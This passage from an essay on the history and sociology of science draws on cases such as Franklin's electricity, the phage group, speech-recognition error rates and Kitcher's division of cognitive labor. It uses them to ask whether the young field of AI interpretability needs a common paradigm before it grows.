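According to *Fluids and forces in eighteenth-century electricity* (2002), historians still consider Franklin's ideas important but now see his theory as one stage in a long evolution rather than a revolution. Kuhn admitted that the theory never quite explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. Franz Aepinus dealt with that problem in 1759 by supposing that ordinary matter repels itself when it has lost its fluid, an idea many of his contemporaries found hard to accept. William Whewell, the Victorian historian of science, counted Aepinus's attempt to make the theory mathematical among the most important steps in the subject. Whewell wrote in his *History of Electricity* that the one-fluid hypothesis occurred to both William Watson and Franklin in about 1747 and "happened to obtain the preference for some time".

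The period before Franklin was also less chaotic than Kuhn suggested. Gauvin writes in *Sparks and Lightning* that until 1752 Nollet's system had wider support than any electrical theory before it. Home argues in *Francis Hauksbee's theory of electricity* that even Hauksbee's theory, from the first decade of the eighteenth century, guided its followers to new experiments just as later theories did. If that is right, work within one school could already look much like normal science.

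Franklin won partly because he solved the problem of the jar, but the IET's *L'Abbe Nollet's dispute with Benjamin Franklin* also gives some of the credit to his reputation. It grew enormously after French experimenters carried out an experiment he had proposed, drawing sparks from a tall metal rod during a storm in May 1752.

In *The Great Instauration of the Eighteenth Century* (2023), the historian Adrian Wilson gives journals most of the credit for the progress of electrical research. The first two appeared in Paris and London in 1665, and others followed. They created an international community in which researchers in Philadelphia could learn of a finding from Leyden and send back an explanation. Wilson also thinks that every important discovery in this history was an accident, including the Leyden jar. Kuhn, however, had argued that a casual explorer might never have found the jar,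 and that people found it because they believed electricity was a fluid and tried to bottle it. Both may be right, since a theory can lead someone to try bottling electricity without leading them to expect a nearly fatal shock.

The end of the century fits Wilson's account better than Kuhn's. In 1786 Luigi and Lucia Galvani found that a dissected frog's legs twitched when two different metals touched them. Luigi concluded that animals produce electricity. Alessandro Volta thought the metals produced it and the frog only detected it. Neither man could produce the effect without both the metals and a frog. To do without the frog, Volta stacked many pairs of metal discs, and in 1800 he announced the pile, the first battery to give a continuous current. He misunderstood how it worked, and chemists soon had a better theory. Electricians had shared foundations for decades by then, but their most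 useful instrument came out of a dispute over the source of the electricity.

Franklin's theory was still useful. It explained the Leyden jar, and the measurements that followed would have been hard to plan without it. But what electricians shared before the field grew was a set of phenomena, a few instruments that anyone could copy, and somewhere to publish. Schuster (2019) thinks Kuhn gave too little weight to his own insight that discovery usually modifies a tradition without overthrowing it. On that reading, the history of electricity gives little support to people who want interpretability to have a theory like Franklin's before it recruits more researchers.

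### The phage group

The physicist Max Delbrück moved from Germany to the United States in 1937 and began studying bacteriophages, or phages, viruses that infect bacteria. They appealed to him because they are about as simple as anything that reproduces. A phage that enters a bacterium can produce a hundred or more copies of itself in half an hour, and an experimenter can count phages by the clear spots they leave on a plate of bacteria.

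At the end of 1940, Max Delbrück met Salvador Luria, a refugee from Italy. Luria later recalled that they were "probably the only two people interested in phage" as a route to molecular biology (quoted in the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs*, 1993). They began experiments together the next summer at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island. Alfred Hershey joined them soon afterwards.

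They got their best-known early result without knowing what genes are. If you add phages to a culture of bacteria, nearly all the bacteria die, but a few survive and pass on their resistance. Some biologists thought contact with the phages made these cells resistant, while others thought the cells were mutants that had arisen earlier, by chance.

Luria and Delbrück saw in 1943 that the two explanations predict different scatter. Grow many small cultures separately, add phage to all of them, and count the survivors. If contact causes resistance, every cell has the same small chance of it, and the counts should follow a Poisson distribution, in which

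variance = mean.

If mutations happen while the cultures are growing, a mutant that appears one division before the end leaves two resistant cells, but one that appears ten divisions before the end leaves 1,024. Most cultures should therefore have few survivors or none, and an occasional one should have a huge number. In one of their experiments, eleven of twenty cultures had no survivors and one had 107. The mean was about 11, and the variance was roughly sixty times the mean, which indicated that the mutations had occurred before the bacteria were exposed to the virus. Luria and Delbrück had learned something fundamental about heredity by counting survivors, and their argument would have worked whether genes were made of protein, DNA or something else.

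Until 1944, most people who studied phages used viruses and bacteria they had isolated themselves. Two laboratories could publish different growth rates without knowing whether their results conflicted or they had just used different viruses. Delbrück persuaded his colleagues to concentrate on seven phages, named T1 to T7, that all infect strain B of *Escherichia coli*. They called this agreement the phage treaty.

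Researchers could join the agreement to study the same viruses, such as T4, without accepting any theory. Interpretability researchers could similarly agree to use one public model and one dictionary of its activations, but their shared material might be less consistent. T4 remained much the same virus from one laboratory to another, whereas a dictionary trained from another seed may have different entries.

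The summer course at Cold Spring Harbor spread the technique. According to Johnston's *Celebrating 60 Years of the Cold Spring Harbor Phage Course*, Delbrück started it in 1945 with a small but varied group, and it ran every summer until 1970. Students learned by doing the standard experiments with the standard viruses. The physicist Leo Szilard and Seymour Benzer, who had worked on semiconductors, both took the course. In Kuhn's terms, the course taught exemplars. A physicist could start producing useful results a few weeks after first handling a phage.

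### Growth before the gene

When the treaty began, most biologists guessed that genes were made of protein. In 1944 Oswald Avery and his colleagues reported that DNA could carry a hereditary trait from one strain of pneumonia bacteria to another, but many geneticists weren't convinced. In 1952 Hershey and Martha Chase labelled the protein of phage T2 with radioactive sulphur and its DNA with radioactive phosphorus. They let the phages attach to bacteria and then used a kitchen blender to shake off what remained outside. This removed most of the protein, but most of the DNA had entered the bacteria, which still produced new phages. The following year James Watson, who had trained in the phage group, and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA.

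Delbrück had gone into biology expecting that heredity might reveal a new principle, perhaps one that existing physics couldn't explain, and Erwin Schrödinger's book *What Is Life?* drew others in with a similar idea. The idea turned out to be wrong. Heredity proved to depend "merely" on "the making and breaking of hydrogen bonds" (Rohn, 2006, *Remembering Max*). The group's results still held, because its phage counts didn't depend on the idea that had attracted many of its members.

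The definition of a gene changed too. Geneticists had treated a gene as the unit of function, mutation, and recombination (the exchange of pieces between chromosomes). In the 1950s Benzer used thousands of mutants of phage T4 to map a small stretch of its DNA. He found that mutation and recombination could happen at many points within a stretch that had a single function, so the three units were not the same. Interpretability researchers who worry that "feature" has several incompatible definitions may find this encouraging. Geneticists worked productively for decades with a muddled concept, and they clarified it because they had so many comparable mutants to map.

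Benzer also needed a strain of *E. coli* outside the treaty, called K. His mutants grew on strain B but not on K, and this difference let him detect very rare exchanges. The treaty's choice of viruses had a worse side effect. The seven T phages nearly always kill the bacteria they infect, and Delbrück long doubted reports that other phages can lie dormant in their hosts for generations. André Lwoff and his colleagues in Paris showed that they can around 1950, using a different bacterium.

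Historians disagree mostly about how much of molecular biology the group can claim. In 1966 its members published a collection of memoirs for Delbrück's sixtieth birthday, *Phage and the Origins of Molecular Biology*. John Kendrew, who had worked out the structure of a protein by X-ray crystallography, complained in a review that the book left out his side of the subject. Watson and Crick had relied on X-ray images, and little in the phage course would have taught anyone to make them. Biochemists made similar complaints. The treaty can explain why phage results could be combined, but the double helix came from people with different methods who happened to meet.

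### Speech recognition and the error rate

Speech recognition is the closest example of a field that grew by agreeing on a numerical measure. Accounts of its modern history usually start with John Pierce, a senior engineer at Bell Labs, who attacked the field in a 1969 letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. Three years earlier, he had chaired a committee whose report badly damaged funding for machine translation.

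*Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015) summarises Pierce's argument and borrows the title of his letter. Pierce thought people hear very little of what others say and fill in the rest from what they know. On a noisy train, native speakers of English can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner can't. He concluded that a machine would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language to recognise speech in general. Pierce also accused the field of deceit and of wasting money. He said its researchers had learned nothing basic or certain, and that what they called experiments were merely experiences.

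Bell Labs stopped its work on speech recognition and resumed it a few years later, when Fumitada Itakura arrived on secondment from the Japanese telephone company NTT.

The defence research agency ARPA (later DARPA) started a large programme just two years after the letter, although people often describe what followed the letter as one long period without funding. In 1971, ARPA's study group set a clear goal, which included a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy system met it in 1976. Funding then largely stopped until the mid-1980s.

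The 1970s programme already had a target and a score, but its teams worked on different tasks. When Dennis Klatt reviewed the results in 1977, he tried to adjust for this by estimating how many words each system had to choose between at a typical point in a sentence.

| System | Typical number of possible next words | Sentences misunderstood |
|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 33 | 5% |
| Hearsay-II, easier grammar | 33 | 9% |
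| Hearsay-II, harder grammar | 46 | 26% |
| System Development Corporation | 105 | 76% |
| HWIM | 196 | 56% |

Harpy had the lowest error rate, but it had one of the easiest tasks. HWIM made eleven times as many errors while choosing among six times as many words, so nobody could tell from these figures which team had the better ideas.

### The common task method

When DARPA returned to speech research in the mid-1980s, its programme manager Charles Wayne had every team work on the same recordings. Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, has told this story in talks and in an obituary of Fred Jelinek, the head of IBM's speech group. The statistician David Donoho made it widely known in *50 Years of Data Science* (2017). Donoho lists three ingredients of this approach: a public set of training examples, competitors who try to learn a rule from it, and a referee who automatically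 scores each rule on test data the competitors haven't seen.

For speech, the government's standards laboratory acted as the referee and the score was the word error rate,

WER = (S + D + I) / N

where N is the number of words someone actually said, S the number the machine got wrong, D the number it left out and I the number it added. One early shared task was about naval ships. If a speaker says "turn the ship to port now" and the machine writes "turn a ship to port", it has changed one word and dropped another, so the error rate is 2/6, or 33%. It would also be 33% if the machine dropped "now" and wrote "starboard" for "port", which would matter a great deal more to the ship.

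On Liberman's account, the method answered Pierce's charge of deceit. DARPA could defend the programme because teams could not fake their scores, and could keep funding it because the scores visibly improved. Liberman also observed that error rates tended to fall by a fixed percentage each year until they approached a floor set by the task, that most of the gain came from many small improvements, and that people found unplanned uses for shared data. Donoho called the method the "secret sauce" of machine learning, which he thought had succeeded mainly in areas where people had applied it systematically. Liberman isn't a neutral witness, since he has directed the consortium that distributes much of this data, but the error rates are public.

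IBM's results on recorded telephone conversations show how far they fell:

| Year | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| 1995 | 43% |
| 2004 | 15.2% |
| 2015 | 8.0% |
| 2017 | 5.5% |

The test recordings changed along the way, so the comparison is rough. The error rate fell by about 11% a year to 2004, 6% a year to 2015, and 17% a year after that, which is not very close to a fixed percentage. In 2016 a team at Microsoft measured professional transcribers' error rate at 5.9% on one of these tests and announced that its system had matched them. IBM then had people transcribe the recordings more carefully and got a human error rate of 5.1%.

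### Scores without understanding

Did anyone come to understand speech better? Jelinek supposedly joked that his system improved every time he fired a linguist. The approach his group did most to establish picks the words W that make

P(A | W) · P(W)

as large as possible, where A is the recorded sound. The first factor says how well the words fit the sound, and the second how likely anyone is to say them. "The ship sails at eight" and "the ship sails at ate" sound identical, so only the second factor can choose between them, and the system estimates it by counting word sequences in a large body of text. This is a crude version of what Pierce said listeners do. He was right that a recogniser needs to know what people are likely to say, but wrong to think it would need a native speaker's intelligence to get useful results.

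In 1989, when the new programme was well under way, its researchers still listed a complete model of the speech signal and its variations among the science they lacked. Noam Chomsky made a general version of this complaint at an MIT symposium in 2011. He said that statistical models of language rely on a notion of success that is new in the history of science, because they count approximating unanalysed data as success. Peter Norvig of Google replied that accurate prediction is a large part of science and that every major speech recogniser used trained probabilistic models. Both men describe the field accurately, but they disagree about whether its results count as science.

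Speech researchers changed their theory but kept scoring systems the same way, which is hard to square with the idea that a field needs a common theory first. Around 2010, some groups began replacing a central part of the standard recogniser with deep neural networks, which most of the field had given up on years earlier. Frank Seide and colleagues at Microsoft reported in 2011 that this cut the error rate on one telephone test from 27.4% to 18.5%. People who distrusted neural networks could check the result on data they already had. Within a few years nearly everyone had switched, and the field kept most of its data, tests and people.

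This approach would be harder to copy in interpretability than it looks. In speech recognition, someone can write down what the speaker said in a recording, so the right answers exist before the research starts. SAE researchers had no such answers to check their dictionaries against.

### Neuroscience and its theory of computation

Neuroscience grew without agreement among researchers on how brains compute. The Society for Neuroscience had about 500 members when it began in 1969 and more than 35,000 four decades later. The number of neurons researchers could record at once also grew. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording estimated in 2011 that it had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s.

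Neuroscientists agree on a good deal, including that the brain consists of separate cells that signal with electrical pulses. Since 1952 they have also had equations, by Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, that describe how a pulse forms. But they have no agreed account of how millions of these cells together produce a memory or a decision.

Growth in neuroscience has still produced results that others can build on, though these seem to be measurements much more than explanations. In 2024 a large collaboration published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons, and any laboratory can now look up which cells connect to the one it studies. But since 1986 researchers have had most of the wiring diagram of a worm with only 302 neurons, and they still can't derive the worm's behaviour from it.

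An attempt to impose a direction on neuroscience from above went badly. The European Union's Human Brain Project started in 2013 with plans to simulate a human brain. The next year, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter that called its approach too narrow and threatened a boycott. The project had the money to hire people to work towards one goal, but many neuroscientists still disagreed with that goal.

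### A microprocessor as a test subject

Neuroscientists can't settle their disagreements partly because nobody knows the right answer for any brain. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording therefore studied something that people understand completely. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Atari games console. They wanted to challenge the belief that neuroscience is limited mainly by a lack of data, which their 2016 preprint described as popular in the field.

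The idea came partly from Yuri Lazebnik, a cell biologist. He had watched the study of cell death grow to thousands of papers a year without, he thought, a matching gain in understanding. In 2002 he imagined biologists trying to repair a radio by removing parts one at a time and naming each part after what went wrong without it. He thought they would fail no matter how many took part, because they lacked a formal language like the one engineers use to describe circuits.

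Jonas and Kording used a simulated chip with 3,510 transistors. They had its full wiring diagram and could record every transistor at every moment, which is far more than anyone can do with a brain. They treated the start-up of three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours".

First they removed transistors one by one, as neuroscientists study patients or animals with damage to one part of the brain. Removing any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any of 1,565 made no difference. The other 385 affected one or two of the games. Those transistors help with basic operations, such as adding two numbers, which one game happened to need at a moment when the others didn't. The chip has no part devoted to Donkey Kong, but a neuroscientist who saw that removing a transistor stopped only that game might announce the discovery of a "Donkey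 Kong transistor".

They then looked for transistors whose activity depended on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, much as Hubel and Wiesel had looked for cells in the visual system that respond to particular images. They found some with strong preferences, although no transistor in the chip is designed to represent brightness. When they averaged the activity over regions of the chip, they saw rhythms like those in brain recordings. When they compressed all the recordings into a few underlying patterns, some matched the chip's clock and the signal that controls memory reads and writes. These matches were real, but they left out nearly everything an engineer would want to know, such as where the chip stores numbers and how it carries out an instruction.

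The lesion result is a warning about necessity, a measure that Barez and colleagues propose for interpretability. A transistor whose removal stops *Donkey Kong* has a necessity of 1, the highest possible. Its sufficiency would be close to zero, because a single transistor can't run a game, so reporting both numbers would make a researcher less likely to be misled. Comparing the transistor with randomly chosen ones would also help, since a random transistor has a 44% chance of being essential to every game.

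### Replies to the microprocessor study

The obvious objection is that a chip is unlike a brain. It has one kind of transistor and runs on a single clock, and its designers had no reason to make it survive the loss of a part. Jonas and Kording agreed that people should be wary of generalising from chips to brains, but they did not accept that the differences excuse the methods' poor results on the chip. Their conclusion is also milder than the headlines suggested. They wrote that many approaches fall short "when used naïvely", which leaves open how well a careful researcher with a good hypothesis would do.

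John Krakauer and colleagues found Jonas and Kording's result sobering but drew a different lesson from it. Their essay, *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, argues that researchers should work out what an animal is doing, and what problem the behaviour solves, before they look for the cells responsible. Jonas and Kording had used whole video games as behaviours without first breaking them into simpler tasks, and a list of what damaging each transistor did could hardly make up for that. On this view, neuroscience has too few careful descriptions of behaviour, and more recordings won't provide them.

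*Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, a commentary from Stanford University, argues that one could explain a chip by describing each module and then using the wiring to show how the modules work together. Neuroscientists have a fairly satisfying account of the single neuron, but they don't know what the brain's modules are, or even whether it has a hierarchy of modules. Interpretability researchers are in much the same position, since they still argue about how to divide a network into parts.

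Interpretability researchers have one advantage over neuroscientists, which is that they can quite easily build a network with a known design. Jonas and Kording had to study a chip because no one can build a brain that way. *Tracr*, a tool that David Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, turns a short human-written program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers can check whether a method recovers the program. These networks are much tidier than trained ones, so passing such a test proves little, but a method that fails it probably shouldn't be taught to hundreds of newcomers.

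### The four fields compared

| Field | Agreed before most of the growth | What growth produced | What people dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Phenomena, simple instruments and journals, but no theory | The Leyden jar, Franklin's theory, Coulomb's law, the battery | Whether Franklin's theory was the turning point |
| Phage group | Seven viruses, one host, and techniques taught in a course | Evidence that phage genes are made of DNA, and a detailed map of part of a gene | How much of molecular biology the group can claim |
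| Speech recognition | Public data and an error rate | Errors down from 43% to 5.5% on telephone speech | Whether better scores meant better understanding |
| Neuroscience | The neuron and how it signals, but no theory of how brains compute | Wiring diagrams and ever larger recordings | Whether the field mainly lacks data, theory or studies of behaviour |

None of these fields waited for a common theory before growing. The phage group and the speech researchers seem to have gained the most from agreeing on what to work on and how to compare results. The cancer researchers who took up oncogenes also shared standard techniques, along with a theory.

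But four cases are very few, and writers chose them knowing how they turned out, as they did with the Berkeley museum and Hooke's microscope. Wilson similarly complains that the standard history of electricity treats the eighteenth century too much as a preparation for the nineteenth. Participants wrote some of the best-known accounts, including the phage group's birthday volume. And fields that agreed on something and then failed seldom get a history. Suppose fifty young fields adopt a common standard, five of them flourish, and historians write only about those five. Readers will see that every successful field had a common standard, but not that nine out of ten fields with one failed. One failure that people do remember is phrenology, the study of character from the shape of the skull. In the 1820s it had an agreed map of the head, a standard method, societies and a journal, and it grew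 very quickly.

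## Whether early agreement slows discovery

Early agreement can slow discovery when researchers agree on something false, as the phrenologists did. It can also slow discovery when they agree on the most promising approach available, because if everyone follows it and it fails, nobody has worked on the alternatives.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher made this argument in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) with a fable about chemists whose individually sensible choices lead to a bad result for their community. The chemists want to know the structure of a very important molecule, and they can either study X-ray photographs or guess and build models. Any single chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so all of them use X-rays, and "they are still working on the problem". Only building models would have revealed the structure.

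### Ten researchers and two approaches

Kitcher's argument works when an approach has diminishing returns, so that the tenth person to join adds less than the first. Suppose ten researchers can choose between two approaches, whose chances of success with n people are

p₁(n) = 0.6n/(n + 2)

p₂(n) = 0.4n/(n + 2).

The first approach is better for any given number of people, but no number can raise its chance above 0.6. If all ten choose it, the chance is 0.6 × 10/12 = 0.50. If six choose the first and four the second, the chances are 0.45 and 0.27. If the approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

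1 − (1 − 0.45)(1 − 0.27) ≈ 0.60.

| On the first approach | On the second | First succeeds | Second succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.59 |

More than half of the gain comes from the first person to leave the majority.

The gain from splitting up depends on how the two approaches are related. To keep the algebra simple, Kitcher assumed that at most one can succeed, which would raise the six-four split's chance of success to 0.45 + 0.27 = 0.72. But if the second approach can succeed only when the first does, the split's chance is 0.45, and all ten researchers should work on the first. Two designs of sparse autoencoder (SAE) may be close to this case, since both fail if networks don't represent things as sparse combinations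 of directions. SAEs and parameter decomposition are probably more independent, although both assume that a network uses only a few of its parts on any one input.

The best split doesn't last if everyone wants to be on the approach that is more likely to succeed. With four people, the second approach has a 0.27 chance of success, while the first would have a 0.47 chance with a seventh member, so one of the four switches. The second approach then has a 0.24 chance, and the first would have a 0.48 chance with another member, so the remaining three leave too and all ten end up on the first approach.

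Kitcher thought ambition could prevent this. Suppose the researchers want a prize, and everyone on a successful approach is equally likely to win it. Each person's chance is then p(n)/n. With all ten on the first approach, each has a chance of 0.50/10 = 0.05, while someone who tries the second alone has a chance of 0.13. People keep switching until seven are on the first approach and three on the second. A member of the larger group then has a chance of 0.067 whether they stay or switch. The community's chance of success is within a percentage point of the best possible.

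An interpretability researcher can publish a conference paper or get a job by slightly improving a popular method, even if the method never achieves what the field hoped for. This makes staying with the majority safer than it is in Kitcher's model.

Ambition also fails when an approach needs a critical mass. If the first few people on it achieve almost nothing, nobody gains by joining alone, and even a large community can remain stuck on its existing approach. Kitcher's remedy was the laboratory head, who can move a whole group at once. A newcomer with one graphics card can't do this, but Google DeepMind's interpretability team did something like it when it gave SAEs a lower priority, and Lee Sharkey's team did it by working together on parameter decomposition.

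A later model suggests that a few researchers who avoid familiar approaches can help everyone else. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) simulated "followers", who tend to use approaches that others have already tried, and "mavericks", who avoid them. The mavericks made the followers more productive, and a mixture of the two was ideal in many of the research domains they considered.

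### When everyone sees every result

Researchers may also abandon a good approach because they trust each other's early results. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this with a computer model that two economists had developed. In it, simulated scientists choose between an old option, whose success rate they know, and a new one that is in fact slightly better. The simulation runs as follows:

1. Each scientist starts with a random degree of confidence that the new option is better.
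2. Those who think it is better try it a fixed number of times. The others use the old option and learn nothing new.
3. Each scientist shows their results to the scientists they have a connection with.
4. Everyone updates their confidence using Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

The community succeeds if everyone settles on the new option. If everyone gives up on it, nobody collects the evidence that could show they were wrong.

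A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the old option works half the time and the new one works either 60% or 40% of the time. A scientist is 60% confident that it is the better one, which means odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Each success multiplies the odds by 1.5 and each failure divides them by 1.5. The new option really does work 60% of the time, but in ten trials it succeeds only four times. The odds become

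1.5 × 1.5⁴ / 1.5⁶ ≈ 0.67,

so the scientist's confidence falls to 40%, and they return to the old option. This isn't very unlikely, since failures will outnumber successes in about one such run out of six. If everyone sees the bad run and has no better results to set against it, they may all give up. If the scientists stand in a ring and see only their neighbours' results, those on the far side keep testing.

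In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Zollman concluded that in some contexts a community is more reliable when its members know less about one another's results. Such a community also takes longer to agree, and this trade-off between reliability and speed was robust in his simulations.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2015), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, replied that fewer connections help only when the problem is hard, meaning that the two options are nearly equal and each scientist has little data. In the example above, a hundred trials would reduce the chance of more failures than successes from one in six to less than one in fifty. With so little risk of being misled, scientists do better to share everything. Zollman (2025) now writes that there is no unequivocal answer to whether more connections are good or bad.

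Some choices in interpretability are probably hard in this sense. Researchers have compared SAE designs without checking whether the differences were larger than those between training runs, so a good design could lose by chance. But keeping researchers apart has drawbacks that Zollman's model leaves out. When the mechanistic interpretability and language-processing communities ignored each other's papers, some of their members reinvented old tools. In the model, the damage occurs because scientists stop testing. A funder can prevent that more directly by paying a few groups to continue with an unpopular method while everyone shares results.

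### The most-cited papers in large fields

Growth itself may cause a field to settle on old ideas. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) examined 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014, with 1.8 billion citations, in 241 subjects. They expected new ideas to do badly in years when researchers published many papers in a subject, for two reasons. Overloaded reviewers and readers judge a new paper by its relation to famous ones, so authors keep their work close to famous papers. And when many new ideas arrive at once, they compete for attention, and none has time to build a following.

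The citations fit this prediction. When electrical engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of all citations. At 100,000 papers a year, they received 16.7%, and the least-cited half's share fell from 43.7% to a little over 20%. Chu and Evans also compared each subject's 50 most-cited papers with the next year's list. In their fitted trend, the correlation between the two rankings rises from 0.25 in a subject with 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 in one with 100,000.

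In a field of 1,000 papers a year, a paper that eventually joined the most-cited 0.1% typically took nine years to do so. In a field of 100,000 papers a year, papers typically reached that group in less than a year or not at all, which suggests that few ideas in large fields gain their audience gradually.

Part of the stability of the lists may be statistical. The fiftieth paper in a small field may have so few citations that chance alone reorders the list every year, whereas the top 50 papers in a huge field have far more citations. A field can also keep making progress while its list stays stable. Chu and Evans point out that the same paper has been the most cited in molecular biology every year since 1982, and hardly anyone would call that field stagnant. The paper describes a quick way to measure small amounts of protein, which people with very different theories can use, so a field's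 rigid canon can consist partly of shared tools.

The causation could also run the other way. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans consider that a small new field might try various lines of inquiry, settle on a fruitful set of papers, and grow because of them. People who want interpretability to find a paradigm before it scales would expect this. Field size still mattered after Chu and Evans accounted for the passage of time, but they couldn't rule this explanation out.

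### Small teams and a disputed index

An earlier study seemed to show that new directions come mostly from small groups. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, used a measure called the disruption index. For a given paper,

D = (nᵢ − nⱼ)/(nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ)

where nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, nⱼ the number that cite both, and nₖ the number that cite only its references. A score near 1 means that later researchers used the paper in place of the work it built on.

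Wu and colleagues found that disruption fell as teams grew, across more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. Papers dropped by 70 percentiles in disruption as teams grew from one author to fifty. About 8.6% of papers by single authors were among the most disruptive 5%, compared with 1.4% of papers by teams of ten. The decline persisted when they compared the same people in teams of different sizes. In UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*, Evans advised funders to back "a bunch of smaller and largely disconnected efforts".

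Even if the finding is right, it is only indirect evidence about agreement, since a thousand people working alone can all pursue the same idea. The pattern also did not hold consistently in engineering and computer science. Wu and colleagues noted that their database covers only journals, while researchers in those fields publish mostly at conferences. Many interpretability researchers also publish mostly at conferences, so the database would miss much of their work too.

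A more serious problem is that the index depends on how many references a paper has. Suppose 30 later papers cite only the paper, 10 cite it along with its references, and 60 cite only the references. Then D = 20/100 = 0.20. If the paper had also cited a famous paper that 900 other later papers cite, D would have been 20/1,000 = 0.02 for the same discovery. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, report that the average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. When they accounted for this growth in 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015, they found that the effect of team size was tiny and turned positive for teams of eight or more.

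Lin, Li and Wu (2025) defended the original result in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*. They reproduced the positive effect but traced it to counting citations for only five years. When they kept the same statistical controls but counted citations for ten years or more, larger teams again looked less disruptive. The three researchers think work by small teams takes longer to attract attention.

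*Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026), a preprint from this month, reopens the dispute. Huang and Xie randomly deleted references until papers by teams of every size had reference lists of similar length. Disruption then rose with team size, whether they counted citations for two years or thirty. They also proposed a new index that compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the results. The new index's mean rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new index ranks a random Nobel Prize-winning paper above a random ordinary one 98% of the time, compared with 73% for the old index.

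The new index may have its own weakness, because an article's score rises with its citations if citations to its reference stay the same. If 10 papers cite an article and 90 others cite its reference, the article scores 10/100 = 0.1. If 810 papers cite the article instead of 10, it scores 810/900 = 0.9. Huang and Xie showed that the length of the reference list can't explain how well their index picks out prize-winning papers, but the number of citations might explain some of it. Larger teams also tend to get more citations. Huang and Xie don't claim that adding an author to a paper makes it more disruptive.

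The two sides also disagree about whether to correct for the length of reference lists. *Nature*'s longer lists may reflect a change of custom, in which case researchers should correct for them. But large teams may cite more because they build on more existing work, and be less disruptive for the same reason. Correcting for references would then hide part of the effect. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) finds some evidence for this second possibility and concludes that analysts risk a biased answer whether or not they correct.

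With so much in doubt, the effect of team size is a poor basis for decisions about interpretability. Chu and Evans used the same disruption scores to find that the share of papers with positive scores falls from 49% in fields with 1,000 papers a year to 13% in fields with 100,000. That result is also in doubt, but their findings about citation shares and rankings don't depend on the scores.

### Kuhn's essential tension

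Kuhn thought that too little commitment also slows discovery. At a 1959 conference in Utah on how to identify creative scientists, he argued that scientists need a firm grounding in a tradition as well as the freedom from preconceptions that others there emphasized. He thought people who work deep inside a tradition are the most likely to overturn it. He called the pull between tradition and free thinking the essential tension, and later used thephrase as the title of a collection of his essays, *The Essential Tension*.

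His argument was that people notice an anomaly only when they know exactly what should have happened. In 1895 Wilhelm Röntgen was running an ordinary experiment with cathode rays when a screen some distance away began to glow. He had covered the apparatus, and nothing he knew about it explained the glow. He investigated, and discovered X-rays. Someone with no firm expectations might have treated the glow as one more curious fact about electricity. (Kuhn added that at least one other investigator had seen the glow and discovered nothing, so training isn't enough.)

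The same thing happens on a smaller scale with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). When an SAE latent fails to activate on some of the inputs it seems to represent, this is puzzling only to someone who expected it to activate on all of them. Researchers who had never committed to the method would have had less reason to look for the fault.

Kuhn's and Kitcher's views can be reconciled, because commitment makes anomalies visible even when researchers are committed to different things. Kuhn himself noted that the professional group has to combine tradition with innovation, but each individual does not. If six researchers believe in one approach and four believe in another, both groups can have the precise expectations he wanted. In Zollman's model, stubborn researchers can have the same effect as missing connections between researchers, because they keep testing the new option after a run of bad results.

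Kitcher gives two examples of useful stubbornness. By the 1790s only a handful of chemists, among them Joseph Priestley, still defended phlogiston, the substance that was supposed to escape from things as they burn. Kuhn thought it was probably unreasonable of Priestley to hold out, but Kitcher thought chemistry was better off because someone gave the theory every chance to succeed. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents. Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway, and they were right that continents move.

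These people were a small minority, so keeping an alternative alive may take only a few researchers. But a lone believer has nobody to check their work, and Kitcher's point about critical mass suggests that some approaches will make no progress unless at least a moderately large group works on them.

### A field of a few hundred people

We can learn little about interpretability at its present size from Chu and Evans's results. The smallest fields in their main comparisons published 1,000 papers a year. Khanbayov and Kurban counted far fewer conference papers on mechanistic interpretability, and they forecast that the field would still be below that size in 2027. If the trend Chu and Evans found extends to fields this small, the list of top papers should still change a good deal from year to year. However, interpretability researchers submit their work to much larger conferences, where overloaded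 reviewers may prefer a familiar method, so they could still face some of the pressure found in larger fields.

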